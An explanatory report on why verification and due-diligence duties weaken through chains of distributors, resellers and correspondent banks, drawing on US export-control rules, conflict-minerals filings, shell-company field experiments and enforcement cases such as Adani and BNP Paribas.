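# How verification duties weaken through chains of intermediaries and resellers

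## What is a verification duty, and how does it pass down a chain?

A verification duty is a legal or contractual obligation to establish who a counterparty is, or what it will do with what it receives. Governments impose these duties on banks and sellers because they are closer to their customers than officials are. A bank must identify a customer and the customer's owners, and learn what business they do, before it opens an account. This is called customer due diligence. An exporter of goods that have military uses mostly has to find out, before shipping them, where they will end up and what they will be used for.

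The duty is easiest to meet when the seller deals with the end user, the party that finally uses the goods, money, computing power or service. In much trade, however, distributors, resellers, freight forwarders and other banks stand in between, and each of these intermediaries knows the parties it deals with directly and often little else. Such chains occur in international banking, export control, the sale of AI chips and rented computing power, and lately among AI agents that hand tasks to other agents.

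### A worked chain

In an invented example, a US manufacturer sells a distributor 500 server processors of a type that needs an export licence for some destinations. The distributor sells them to a reseller in another country, which sells them to a system builder. The system builder assembles servers with them and delivers the servers to a weather institute, the declared end user.

| Party | What it can see | What it hears from others | What it signs |
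|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The distributor's accounts, warehouse and past orders | The distributor names the weather institute as end user | An export filing that repeats the institute's name |
| Distributor | The reseller's orders, payments and delivery address | The reseller names the institute | A statement to the manufacturer of who the end user is |
| Reseller | The system builder's order and bank details | The system builder names the institute | The same statement, addressed to the distributor |
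| System builder | The institute's order, and its machine room if the builder installs the servers | The institute describes its forecasting work | The same statement, addressed to the reseller |
| End user | Its own use of the servers | Nothing on which it needs to rely | A promise to the builder to use the servers for forecasting and not to resell them |

As goods move down this chain, attestations move up it. An attestation is one party's signed assurance that a condition is met, on which another party relies. The manufacturer's filing rests on four attestations, each relying on the one below it, and only the system builder has dealt with the institute. The reseller could have telephoned the institute, or asked whether its building had the power supply for 500 processors. That would have been an independent check, in which a party gathers its own evidence about the end user. If the reseller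 just forwards what the builder wrote, it has made a relayed check, and the distributor above it learns only what the builder chose to write.

Now suppose that the system builder is a front company, which appears as the buyer but acts for someone else, and that the institute never ordered anything. The builder forges the institute's promise and sends the servers to a barred buyer, which export officials call diversion. The reseller, the distributor and the manufacturer then each sign a false statement that they believe is true.

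US rules allow much of this reliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sets out what it expects of sellers in its "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. An exporter must look out for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, and must inquire if it finds one. If it finds none, and no specific rule requires more, it has no duty to "go behind" the customer's representations and may repeat them in the documents it files with the government.

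### Whom the law binds

Legislators can extend a verification duty past the first sale in three ways, which differ in who is accountable to whom when servers are diverted.

The law may bind every party directly, as US export control does. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, states the principle as "the law follows the goods". It describes an exporter that ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks the distributor to send it on to Iran. US law treats this as a reexport to Iran, and both companies could be liable. The rules also cover a change of user within one foreign country. The reseller and the system builder in the example chain therefore owe duties to the US government even if neither has dealt with an American company.

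The newest example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers only later, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule therefore covers a holder of the chips who had no part in the original transaction. Enforcing it against a small reseller abroad may be difficult. Officials can cut a foreign firm off from American goods, but this hurts only a firm that wants more of them. Prosecutors can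 also bring charges, though they need a defendant within reach.

A second way is to bind the first party and have it pass the duty on by contract. The Commerce Department proposed this in 2024 for companies that rent out computing power, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, written for the law firm Fenwick. A US cloud provider would have to make its foreign resellers run their own programmes for identifying customers. The provider would also have to certify its own programme every year, hand over a reseller's written programme within ten business days of a government request, and end its dealings within 30 days with any reseller found to have no programme. The foreign reseller would answer mainly to the provider, which could do nothing worse than stop selling to it. A contract also binds only those who sign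 it. In the example chain, the manufacturer's agreement with the distributor gives the manufacturer no claim on the system builder unless the distributor has written the same terms into its contract with the reseller, and the reseller into its own with the builder.

Banking regulators use a third arrangement, in which one party may rely on another's check but stays responsible if that check was bad. The international standard appears in *Recommendation 17*, as published by CFATF, the Caribbean branch of the Financial Action Task Force, which is the intergovernmental body that writes anti-money-laundering rules. A bank may let another institution identify a customer for it if the bank obtains the resulting information immediately and satisfies itself that it can get copies of the documents without delay. The bank must also satisfy itself that the other institution is supervised and has its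 own measures for due diligence and record-keeping. CFATF distinguishes this from outsourcing, where the outside firm applies the bank's procedures under the bank's control. The institution on which a bank relies normally has its own relationship with the customer and applies its own procedures, so the bank accepts the result of a check it did not design.

The BIS guidance is more lenient than this standard. It lets an exporter rely on the customer, who has the strongest reason to lie, and does not require anyone to supervise that customer. Where a violation of the export rules depends on the exporter's knowledge, an exporter that relied on the customer in good faith and saw no red flag will usually not have committed one.

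Actual chains mix these arrangements. US law binds a chipmaker's distributors directly, and the chipmaker can also write audit rights into its distribution contracts, though it may not use them much. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that none of the four chipmakers it examined (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) audited all of its distributors for export compliance every year.

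### Knowledge, and the advantage of not asking

Under a knowledge standard, a party is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the violation, while strict liability has no such condition. US law uses both. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, can impose civil penalties on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction was unlawful. But criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, require willfulness, according to the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice. The practice guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) likewise gives a willful or knowing violation as the usual threshold.

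The export rules define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition, which dates to 1996 according to the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids facts. BIS adds that one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

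Even so, the standard gives the manufacturer in the example a reason not to ask some questions. If it asks the distributor for the names of the reseller's customers, a reassuring answer only lets it make a sale it would have made anyway, but a worrying answer is a red flag that it must investigate. It may then have to apply for a licence or lose the order, and if it ships regardless, it risks being found to have had "knowledge". As long as the manufacturer hasn't learned of anything suspicious, asking exposes it to expense and legal risk, while other people get most of the benefit of a true answer.

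BIS guidance tells companies "Do not self-blind", and gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. Such a policy would not protect the firm and would usually make the case against it worse. But the instruction applies to information that reaches a firm "in the normal course of business". In a chain of five parties, very little about the end user reaches the manufacturer that way, so it can stay ignorant without blocking anything.

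Two later red flags partly close this gap. The first treats not knowing the end user as suspicious in itself. If a distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customise for the user, the seller must find out who the real user is before shipping. BIS applies the same reasoning to advanced computing items. The second creates an "affirmative duty" to work out how much of a foreign company is owned by parties on a US restricted list, once the seller knows that it has such owners. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps this second red flag on hold until 10 January 2027. The guidance has modest legal standing in any case. It still includes a sentence stating that it does not change or interpret the regulations, although BIS (2004) proposed to delete that sentence and write the red flags into a formal safe harbour.

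Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a violation it didn't know about, but its state of mind still affects how much it pays. In May 2026 the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million because of 32 dollar payments, totalling about $192 million, for liquefied petroleum gas that turned out to be Iranian. Here the check ran the other way along the chain, from a buyer towards the source of the goods. Adani had bought from a Dubai trader, screened the sellers and ships against the sanctions list, and read shipping papers that gave the origin of the first cargo as Sohar in Oman. According to OFAC (2026), Sohar had no facilities at the time for exporting fully refrigerated gas, which is how that cargo arrived. The prices were implausibly low, and on at least four occasions Adani learned of outside suspicions that the trader's cargoes were Iranian. Its staff appear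 to have believed that they didn't need to inquire further if the papers looked valid. OFAC counted recklessness and "reason to know" as aggravating factors and classed the case as egregious. Because of that classification and the lack of voluntary disclosure, the starting penalty was the legal maximum of $384 million. A company that had missed less obvious warning signs could still have been liable, but it would have had a good argument for paying less.

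### What "weaken" can mean

People who call a check weak may have any of three failures in mind, and the remedies differ.

Firms further along a chain may receive less information about the customer. In 2023 the Latvian subsidiary of Swedbank settled with OFAC over 386 payments that a customer had sent through US banks while logged in from a sanctioned territory. The Latvian bank ran the online platform and could see the customer's internet address. A US bank further along would ordinarily see only a payment order from Latvia.

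Less effort may go into checking. Adani had the warnings, but it had no one who compared the papers with the port, or the ships' declared positions with their movements. More information would not have fixed that, because the company made little use of what it had.

A chain can also leave nobody to hold to account afterwards. In the case of the forged promise from the weather institute, if no red flag reached the reseller, the distributor or the manufacturer, then all three followed the rules and none of them is liable under a knowledge standard. The only culpable party is the fourth seller, the front company, which may have dissolved by the time anyone opens a server.

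These failures can occur separately. Adani's checks failed for lack of effort, but accountability still worked, to the extent of $275 million. A chain can also have excellent records and diligent staff but end in a country whose courts will not act. Adding intermediaries can plausibly cause all three failures, through different mechanisms and at different rates.

### What the evidence can show

Prosecutions and settlements give the most detail on how a false end user gets into export papers, because investigators can compel emails, invoices and bank records. In 2021 a Dubai subsidiary of the engineering group Alfa Laval settled with OFAC over tank-cleaning units meant for Iran. The US company that exported them had believed a Dubai firm was the end user. Investigators found a memo, passed to Alfa Laval's sales staff, that explained how to buy the goods and hide their destination.

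Such cases show how chains fail but not how often, because the sample includes only failures that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 diversions run through a single intermediary and 100 run through four, and investigators catch one in five of the first kind and one in twenty of the second. The court records will then hold 20 short chains and 5 long ones, and a reader will conclude that short chains account for four-fifths of the problem when they account for half. Successful checks are also missing, since a manufacturer that turns away a doubtful order creates no court file. Chance also affects which cases surface. For example, Adani stopped its imports and began its own investigation only after public reports of the allegations in June 2025.

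Audits and government inspections can do better if the auditor picks subjects without regard to suspicion, but often the auditor doesn't. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations chose its four chipmakers because their products kept turning up in Russian weapons, though it did not assume that they complied better or worse than other firms. Field experiments avoid this problem by design. Researchers approach many firms under an assumed identity and count how many ask for proof of it. This gives a true rate, but only for the first contact between a firm and a stranger.

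Trade data cover all recorded goods, so they can reveal changes in the overall flow that no collection of court cases could. The Senate staff cite customs figures from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, on Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield. These imports were $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions of February 2022, fell to $565 million a month in the half-year after them, and recovered to $932 million a month between January and October 2023. The monthly totals don't show which distributor or reseller failed to check, or how many of the shipments passed through anyone who had a duty to do so.

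## Why do checks weaken as intermediaries are added, and when do they not?

Adding parties to a chain rarely makes it as safe as it should, even when every party has a duty to check. In the weather-institute example, four companies sell the processors before the institute gets them. If each investigated the institute for itself, an impostor would have to fool all four. Simple probability helps to explain why real chains usually offer less protection than this.

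### Independent checks

Several weak checks would add up to a good one if they were independent. Suppose n parties each independently check the end user, and each check catches a bad user with probability q. All n parties miss a bad user with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one catches the user with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.3, one check catches 30% of bad users and five checks together catch 83%.

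The calculation assumes that a party that discovers something wrong stops the sale or warns somebody who can. It also assumes that one party's miss doesn't make the next party's miss more likely. This second assumption is often false, because all five may be looking at the same forged documents. Suppose that half of all bad users have forged papers that no party can detect, and that each party catches users in the other half with probability 0.6. A single check still catches 30% of bad users on average, but five checks now catch only 49%, and no number of checks can catch more than 50%.

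Parties also differ in how much they can see of the end user. If the party next to the user catches 30% of bad users, and that rate halves with each step back from the user, five checks together catch 48%. The extra intermediaries still help in this case, though the fifth adds only about one percentage point.

### Relayed checks

If the parties only relay what they are told, and each passes on true information with probability r, true information gets through n steps with probability rⁿ. If r is 0.9, the probability after five steps is 59%, and each additional party lowers it. Nobody has to lie for r to fall below 1. A clerk may misread a foreign name, or a distributor may withhold its customer's name because it fears the manufacturer will start selling to that customer directly. In the other 41% of cases, the manufacturer may still get a signed statement that looks the same as a true one.

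The formula again treats the parties as unrelated, but here the truth is more likely to get through if they are alike. Five subsidiaries of one group that is either honest throughout or dishonest throughout would deliver the truth 90% of the time. A single party working for the evader has the opposite effect, because r is zero at that point, however careful the others are.

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses the same arithmetic to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In its model, each layer of managers gets the layer below to do only a fraction of what it intends, and the losses compound. Inside a firm, an executive can limit these losses by skipping a layer to question staff directly, or by dismissing a manager who misreports. The manufacturer in the example has neither power over a reseller it has no contract with, so r is probably lower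 between companies than inside one.

### What happens when companies must ask their suppliers

US rules on "conflict minerals" have produced more than ten years of public filings by companies that had to make inquiries through a chain of suppliers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires certain companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or an adjoining country. Armed groups there profit from mining. The inquiry starts with the buyer and works back towards the source, and a phone maker may be many suppliers away from the mine.

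In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) examined every report that more than 1,300 corporations had submitted. Almost 80% of the corporations admitted they could not determine the country of origin, and 1% could certify with confidence that their products were conflict-free. Kim and Davis found that firms with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. This is fairly direct evidence that complexity itself does harm, although dispersion is not the same as the number of links in a chain.

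The newest official review is *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 disclosures that companies filed in 2023. About 94% of companies had gone beyond a first inquiry and carried out due diligence on the source of their minerals. Of those, 62% still could not say whether the minerals came from the region, 33% concluded that they might have, and none could rule it out.

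There is no clear improvement over time. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) put the comparable figure at 67% for filings in 2015, and later GAO reviews put it at 44% for 2020 and 53% for 2022. These sample estimates have margins of error of up to ten percentage points, so some of the movement may be noise. Companies did get better at the preliminary inquiry, with 63% reaching some view of the minerals' origin in 2023, compared with 49% in 2015.

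About 95% of the companies surveyed their suppliers, mostly with a standard questionnaire. According to GAO, some distributors refuse to fill in the form because they didn't manufacture anything, and some suppliers answer for everything they sell, so the customer receives a list of sources that may have nothing to do with the parts it bought. Of the companies that ran a survey, 42% reported that not every supplier had answered, and 43% of companies reported incomplete or inaccurate answers.

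Checks weaken further when a company has many suppliers as well as a long supply chain. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers across its tiers, and it needs an answer from all of them to be sure about its products. If each supplier answers correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 answer correctly is about 0.004%. At 99.9%, the chance is about 37%. An exporter tracing one batch of servers to one user has a much narrower task, so GAO's 62% is not a forecast for export control.

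Some of the failure also comes from lack of effort. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, judged that only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence in their 2014 filings. Companies have also had little reason to fear enforcement. The rule still applied to reports due in June 2026, but the SEC has exempted companies from enforcement of some of the due-diligence provisions (Skadden, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, 2026). The chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) have asked President Trump to end or at least loosen the requirements. They cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and they point out that the Commerce Department itself could not determine whether minerals from particular smelters had financed armed groups.

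Smelters and refiners are still the most promising place to check. Relatively few of them process these minerals worldwide, and GAO calls them a "choke point". Outside auditors examine a smelter's management and sourcing, which is much closer to an independent check than a questionnaire is. About 79% of companies used such audits. A phone maker that knows its smelters can therefore rely on the audits instead of its suppliers' word about what happened further back. But the audit organisations often withhold which countries a smelter buys from, because smelters consider this a commercial secret. Some smelters have also left the audit programmes, arguing that the SEC rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers.

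### The evader chooses the route

An evader can choose its intermediaries, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a fixed chain. If k distributors could supply it and each independently refuses with probability p, at least one accepts with probability 1 − pᵏ. If ten distributors each refuse 90% of the time, the evader finds a supplier 65% of the time. Each distributor would have to refuse about 99% of the time to reduce that to 10%.

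Adding intermediaries can therefore help or hurt, depending on where they are added. When companies handle the goods one after the other, each has a chance to stop a bad sale, but when they compete for the same sale, an evader turned down by one can try the next. If a manufacturer appoints ten more distributors in a region, the chain gets no longer, but the manufacturer's controls become closer to those of the most careless distributor.

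In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examines laws that punish third parties for failing to prevent other people's misconduct. He defines a gatekeeper as a private party that can block a wrong by withholding its cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign. One of his conditions for making gatekeepers liable is that they can reliably prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer, which they can't do if p is 0.9 and k is 10.

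The 65% figure assumes that each distributor refuses buyers independently. If all ten use one shared list and refuse the same buyers, the evader gets through only 10% of the time, however many distributors it tries. The evader's odds are also high because the basic formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Reporting refusals changes this. If one refusal in five leads to a warning that shuts the evader out of the whole market, its chance of finding a willing distributor among the ten falls to 34%.

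For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy such a search is in practice. They posed as would-be customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries. These agents sell shell companies, which have no real business but can still hold bank accounts and property. If the agent doesn't ask for proof of the buyer's identity, investigators usually have no way to find the owner later, as EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* explains.

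*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries, each wanting a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. In every email, the consultant asked about the price and which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers wrote to each agent twice, at least three months apart, and randomly varied the customer's nationality and some of the wording so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They judged compliance mainly by whether the agent insisted on a government-issued photo identity document from the owner.

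The researchers reported in 2012 that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity document. If replies were independent, an evader who received five of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one agent that didn't require proper identification. Agents in one country tend to follow the same law, so five replies from the same country would improve the evader's chances less, but the evader can write to agents in any country. An agent might also have become stricter once a customer tried to pay.

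The same three researchers then turned to banks, which regulators supervise far more closely. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), they set up a dozen real shell companies and asked 5,000 internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies came from countries that banks are supposed to associate with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others from places such as New Zealand. According to an earlier conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), the emails also mentioned business of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to test whether banks relax their standards for richer customers. The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails (22.7%). Caution probably doesn't explain most of the silence, since about three quarters of the banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless inquiry.

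The banks reacted moderately to risk, an effect Findley and colleagues describe as small, and not at all to the amount of money. According to the draft, banks that noticed a risky customer tended to refuse it and did not ask the remaining risky customers for more proof. The 116 scholars asked to predict the results had expected a much stronger response. Findley and colleagues suggest that large organisations follow "scripts", standard procedures that leave the employee who answers the email little room for judgement. If so, this also affects the first formula, because banks that follow much the same script will tend to miss the same customers, and five banks in a row will offer less protection than five unrelated checks.

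### When it pays to check

A party with a duty to check may still find it cheaper not to. In a simple model, it checks if checking costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being traced, which is the chance that the order is a diversion and investigators connect the party with it. The model assumes that a party that checks avoids the penalty.

In the table below, which uses invented figures, the system builder is an honest firm and the supposed weather institute is the impostor. The penalty is $1 million for every party. Investigators who find a diverted server can read the manufacturer's name on the processor, but they need another company's records to identify each later party, and some of those records are abroad. The table therefore assumes that the chance of being traced halves with every link.

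| Party | Cost of a check | Chance of being traced | Expected penalty | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | Yes |
| Distributor | $16,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | Yes |
| Reseller | $14,000 | 1.25% | $12,500 | No |
| System builder | $8,000 | 0.625% | $6,250 | No |

The builder could check users most cheaply and with the most information, but it has the least reason to do so. Suppose the four parties' checks vary in quality as in the earlier example, with the builder's catching 30% of bad users and the manufacturer's about 4%. The two parties that do check then catch 11% of bad users between them, while the other two would have caught 40%.

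A larger penalty would help only up to a point. A builder with $300,000 in assets cannot lose $1 million, so its expected loss is under $2,000, and a higher fine would not change that. Raising the chance of being traced would work better, but government inspectors visit few of the places that receive controlled goods. A knowledge standard further weakens the incentive to check.

A party may also drop its own check because it trusts the checks of others. If the distributor believed that the parties below it had already stopped half of all bad users, it would lower its estimate of its expected penalty from $25,000 to $12,500, which is less than its check costs. If that belief were wrong, the chain would lose the distributor's check without the protection the distributor had assumed.

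The model also leaves out the money an intermediary earns by keeping quiet. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) studies an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor can hide what it finds but can't invent evidence, and the worker is willing to pay for silence. The owner must then pay the supervisor at least as much for bad news as the worker would pay to suppress it, or reduce what the worker gains from concealment. A reseller's incentives are worse than the supervisor's because it normally earns its margin only if the sale goes through. The buyer's ordinary payment therefore already rewards silence, while the manufacturer pays nothing for a warning.

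Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) tested a version of this temptation in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, by emailing company-formation agents as invented customers. Agents complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. References to international law had no significant effect. Mentioning the US tax authority made agents less willing to offer an anonymous company, but it also made fewer of them ask for the proper documents. Some agents dropped the customer, as the banks later did, and few looked more closely.

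Agents in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than agents in rich OECD countries. One explanation, based on the incentive model, is that large countries had spent years pressing offshore centres to tighten their laws, while in many other places anybody could sell companies without supervision. EGAP likewise concludes that compliance appears to depend heavily on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit the agents. Stricter laws may achieve little without that vigilance. Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 new approaches, after a decade in which countries had introduced stricter rules on shell companies. Their initial results showed no sign of improvement, and compliance may even have declined.

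### Delegating to avoid blame

An intermediary can be useful to the party above it because it will do what that party would rather not do itself. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber tested this in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), a laboratory study in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Some decided themselves, and others hired an agent to decide for them. Agents competed for this work, and the people hiring could switch agents after seeing what the last one had done. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The people hiring didn't have to order agents to be selfish, because they could keep the ones whose results they liked. A manufacturer that favours distributors that sell the most and raise the fewest awkward questions may end up in a similar position without intending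 to help an evader.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets blamed when a decision can be delegated. Each group had a decision-maker, a possible delegate and two recipients. One option gave everybody five points, and the other gave the decision-maker and the delegate nine each and the recipients one each. The decision-maker could choose between them or leave the choice to the delegate, and afterwards a recipient could pay to punish either the decision-maker or the delegate. When the delegate chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the delegate, even though the decision-maker had handed over the choice and received the same nine points. Decision-makers also delegated far more often when recipients could punish.

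Both experiments used small sums and a single step of delegation, and neither involved any verification. Researchers have since run related experiments in which the delegate is an AI system. The results suggest that, in a chain of companies, the penalty in the incentive model may shrink when a company puts someone else between itself and the harm, at least where the penalty depends on how blameworthy the company looks to a judge, an official or the public. Strict liability partly offsets this effect.

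## What do banks know about the customers of other banks?

A bank in New York may handle a payment for someone it has never heard of because a foreign bank it knows has asked it to. The foreign bank may or may not have checked the customer. Regulators have had to decide how much the New York bank should find out for itself, and banks have found several ways to keep it from learning anything about the customer.

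### How a dollar payment crosses several banks

Suppose, in an invented example, that a tyre importer owes $50,000 to a supplier abroad. The importer's account is at Bank A, a small local bank, and the supplier's is at Bank D. Bank A has no dollar account in the United States, but it has one with Bank B, a larger bank in the region. Banks B and D both have accounts with Bank C in New York. The payment takes four steps:

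1. The importer instructs Bank A, which deducts $50,000 from the importer's account.
2. Bank A instructs Bank B, which deducts the same sum from Bank A's account.
3. Bank B instructs Bank C, which deducts the sum from Bank B's account and adds it to Bank D's.
4. Bank C notifies Bank D, which adds the sum to the supplier's account.

No cash moves. Each bank changes the balances of its own customers and sends a message to the next bank.

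Bank B's account with Bank C is a correspondent account. Bank C is the correspondent bank, and Bank B is the respondent. Large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of other banks, according to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016).

Bank A has a nested relationship with Bank C, meaning that it reaches New York through Bank B's account at Bank C. Bank C has never examined Bank A, and may not know that Bank A is involved if Bank B leaves its name out of the payment message. Bank A might also serve a money-transfer firm with customers of its own, which would put the person paying another step away from Bank C. Some respondent banks instead offer payable-through accounts, which let their customers use the account at the correspondent bank directly, for instance by writing cheques on it.

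Only Bank A has met the importer and can easily ask for a passport or visit the warehouse. Bank C's advantage is that it handles payments for many banks at once. If the same unknown company receives money from customers of six respondents, Bank C may be the only bank that can notice.

### What the correspondent must find out

FATF's Recommendation 13 sets out what a correspondent bank must do before it opens an account for a foreign bank, called the respondent. It must learn about the respondent's business and reputation, how well its government supervises it, and whether anyone has investigated it for money laundering. It must assess the respondent's own controls, get approval from senior management, and agree with the respondent on who is responsible for what. It may not deal with shell banks, which have no real presence in the country that licensed them and belong to no supervised group.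 The ordinary rules on customer due diligence also apply, so the correspondent must find out who owns the respondent. Where the risk is higher, FATF suggests interviewing the respondent's compliance officers or visiting its offices.

In the example, all of this concerns Bank B, not the importer. FATF said in 2016 that its standards do not require a correspondent to carry out due diligence on the respondent's individual customers. Some banks had come to believe that they had to do so, under a supposed duty to "know your customer's customer". Two months before FATF's statement, five US agencies had issued a fact sheet telling US banks that they have "no general requirement" to check a foreign bank's customers (summarised in JD Supra's *Treasury and Other Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts*).

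FATF set this limit mainly because it feared that banks would otherwise stop serving whole countries and push payments into unregulated channels. The limit is also practical, because without it a correspondent with 1,000 respondents, each with a million customers, would have to examine a billion people, most of whom will never send a dollar payment through New York. The correspondent has no contract with these people, and in most cases it could only ask the respondent for copies of documents the respondent had already collected. It would spend a great deal of money and still be relying on the respondent's check.

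Payable-through accounts are the exception, because the respondent's customers use the correspondent's account directly. The correspondent must be able to identify whoever is using the account. It must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked those customers and will hand over the results on request.

Under Recommendation 17, a bank may rely on another institution's check but remains responsible for it. FATF's guidance applies this rule to a correspondent that relies on another bank's file on the same respondent. If Bank C accepts such a file on Bank B and the file is wrong, Bank C is responsible for the error. But the importer isn't Bank C's customer, so Bank C had no duty to identify the importer, and Recommendation 17 does not make it responsible for Bank A's mistakes.

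Bank C is supposed to monitor Bank B's account for unusual activity, such as payments that don't fit the business Bank B described when it opened the account, rather than check the importer itself. If a payment looks odd, Bank C sends Bank B a request for information, normally after the payment has gone through. It might ask how long the customer has banked with Bank B, who owns the company, where the money came from and what the payment was for. If Bank B answers late or vaguely, Bank C may report the payment to the authorities as suspicious. FATF also expects correspondents to know which nested banks use an account and where they operate, and to look for any that the respondent has not disclosed.

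Monitoring gives Bank C an independent check only on the pattern of payments, because Bank C has its own records of them. When Bank C requests information about a customer, the answer is another relayed check. It comes from a respondent that earns fees from that customer, and Bank C usually cannot verify it without help, although governments have some powers to demand a foreign bank's records directly.

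Governments sometimes ask banks to do more about one named party. In *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, barred US banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione, a Cambodian financial group. It also told them to take reasonable steps to keep Huione from using the accounts of other foreign banks. Looking for one named nested user is much easier than identifying all of them, but it works only if the payment data contains the name or something that leads to it.

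### Names that never reached New York

US banks run payment messages from abroad through filters, software that searches the text for sanctioned people, companies and countries. A filter can only find names that appear in the message.

Banks can send a payment like the importer's in two ways. In a serial payment, one message carrying the customer's details passes from bank to bank. In a cover payment, Bank A sends the details straight to Bank D, and a second message goes through the correspondents to move the money. Banks have legitimate reasons to use cover payments, such as letting Bank D learn about the payment sooner. But until 2009 the standard format for the second message, the MT202, had no fields for the customers at either end, so Bank C would see only one bank paying another.

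BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, used this gap for years. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* for its 2014 prosecution, the bank admitted that it had moved at least $8.8 billion through the US financial system between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Iranian, Cuban and other parties under US sanctions. According to OFAC, some BNP Paribas offices were more likely to name the originating bank accurately when that bank was not under sanctions. When it was, they often left optional fields blank or entered BNP Paribas's own name.

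Customers often asked the bank to leave their names out of payment messages. One Sudanese client twice told it to transfer $900,000 "without mentioning our name". Employees frequently stamped such orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO", so the paperwork in Geneva already carried the warning that an American filter should have produced. Until 2004 the bank's internal policy on Sudanese dollar payments read "Do not list in any case the name of Sudanese entities" in messages to American banks.

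The Geneva subsidiary also hid its clients by adding intermediaries. It held accounts for unrelated foreign banks, which its staff called "satellite banks". A Sudanese bank that wanted to pay somebody in dollars first transferred the money to a satellite bank's account in Geneva. Both accounts were at BNP Paribas, so this transfer did not pass through the United States. The satellite bank then paid the final recipient through a US bank without naming the Sudanese bank. Geneva staff often had the satellite banks wait a day or two before making the second payment, so that nobody in New York could match the two amounts. In 2005 a compliance officer in Geneva counted nine Arab banks that did nothing there except clear dollars for Sudanese banks.

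This method shows how little a bank can verify from a payment message. The US bank had the correct name of the bank that sent the money, but it could not see the transfer from the day before, which was recorded only in BNP Paribas's books.

After regulators criticised BNP Paribas's New York branch in 2004, executives also moved the sanctioned business to an American bank that BNP Paribas did not own, partly to reduce the branch's exposure to US enforcement. An outside law firm had suggested, wrongly, that BNP Paribas might then escape penalties. An internal email from 2006 described the problem as "in some ways shifted onto" the other bank. That bank screened the payment messages, but BNP Paribas had already removed the information it was looking for. When a US bank did block a payment connected with Cuba, BNP Paribas sometimes deleted the reference to Cuba and resent the payment through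 a different US bank.

Independent checks by two intermediary banks caught a BNP Paribas client with links to Iran. BNP Paribas's own files showed that the client, a Dubai company selling petroleum gas, belonged entirely to an Iranian energy group. In December 2011 a British bank blocked one of the company's payments because of its links to Iran. A month later the US branch of a German bank rejected another after its own research showed that the company was "controlled from Iran". BNP Paribas still processed about $586 million for the company between the first blocked payment and November 2012. It eventually pleaded guilty and accepted a penalty of nearly $9 billion, the Justice Department announced.

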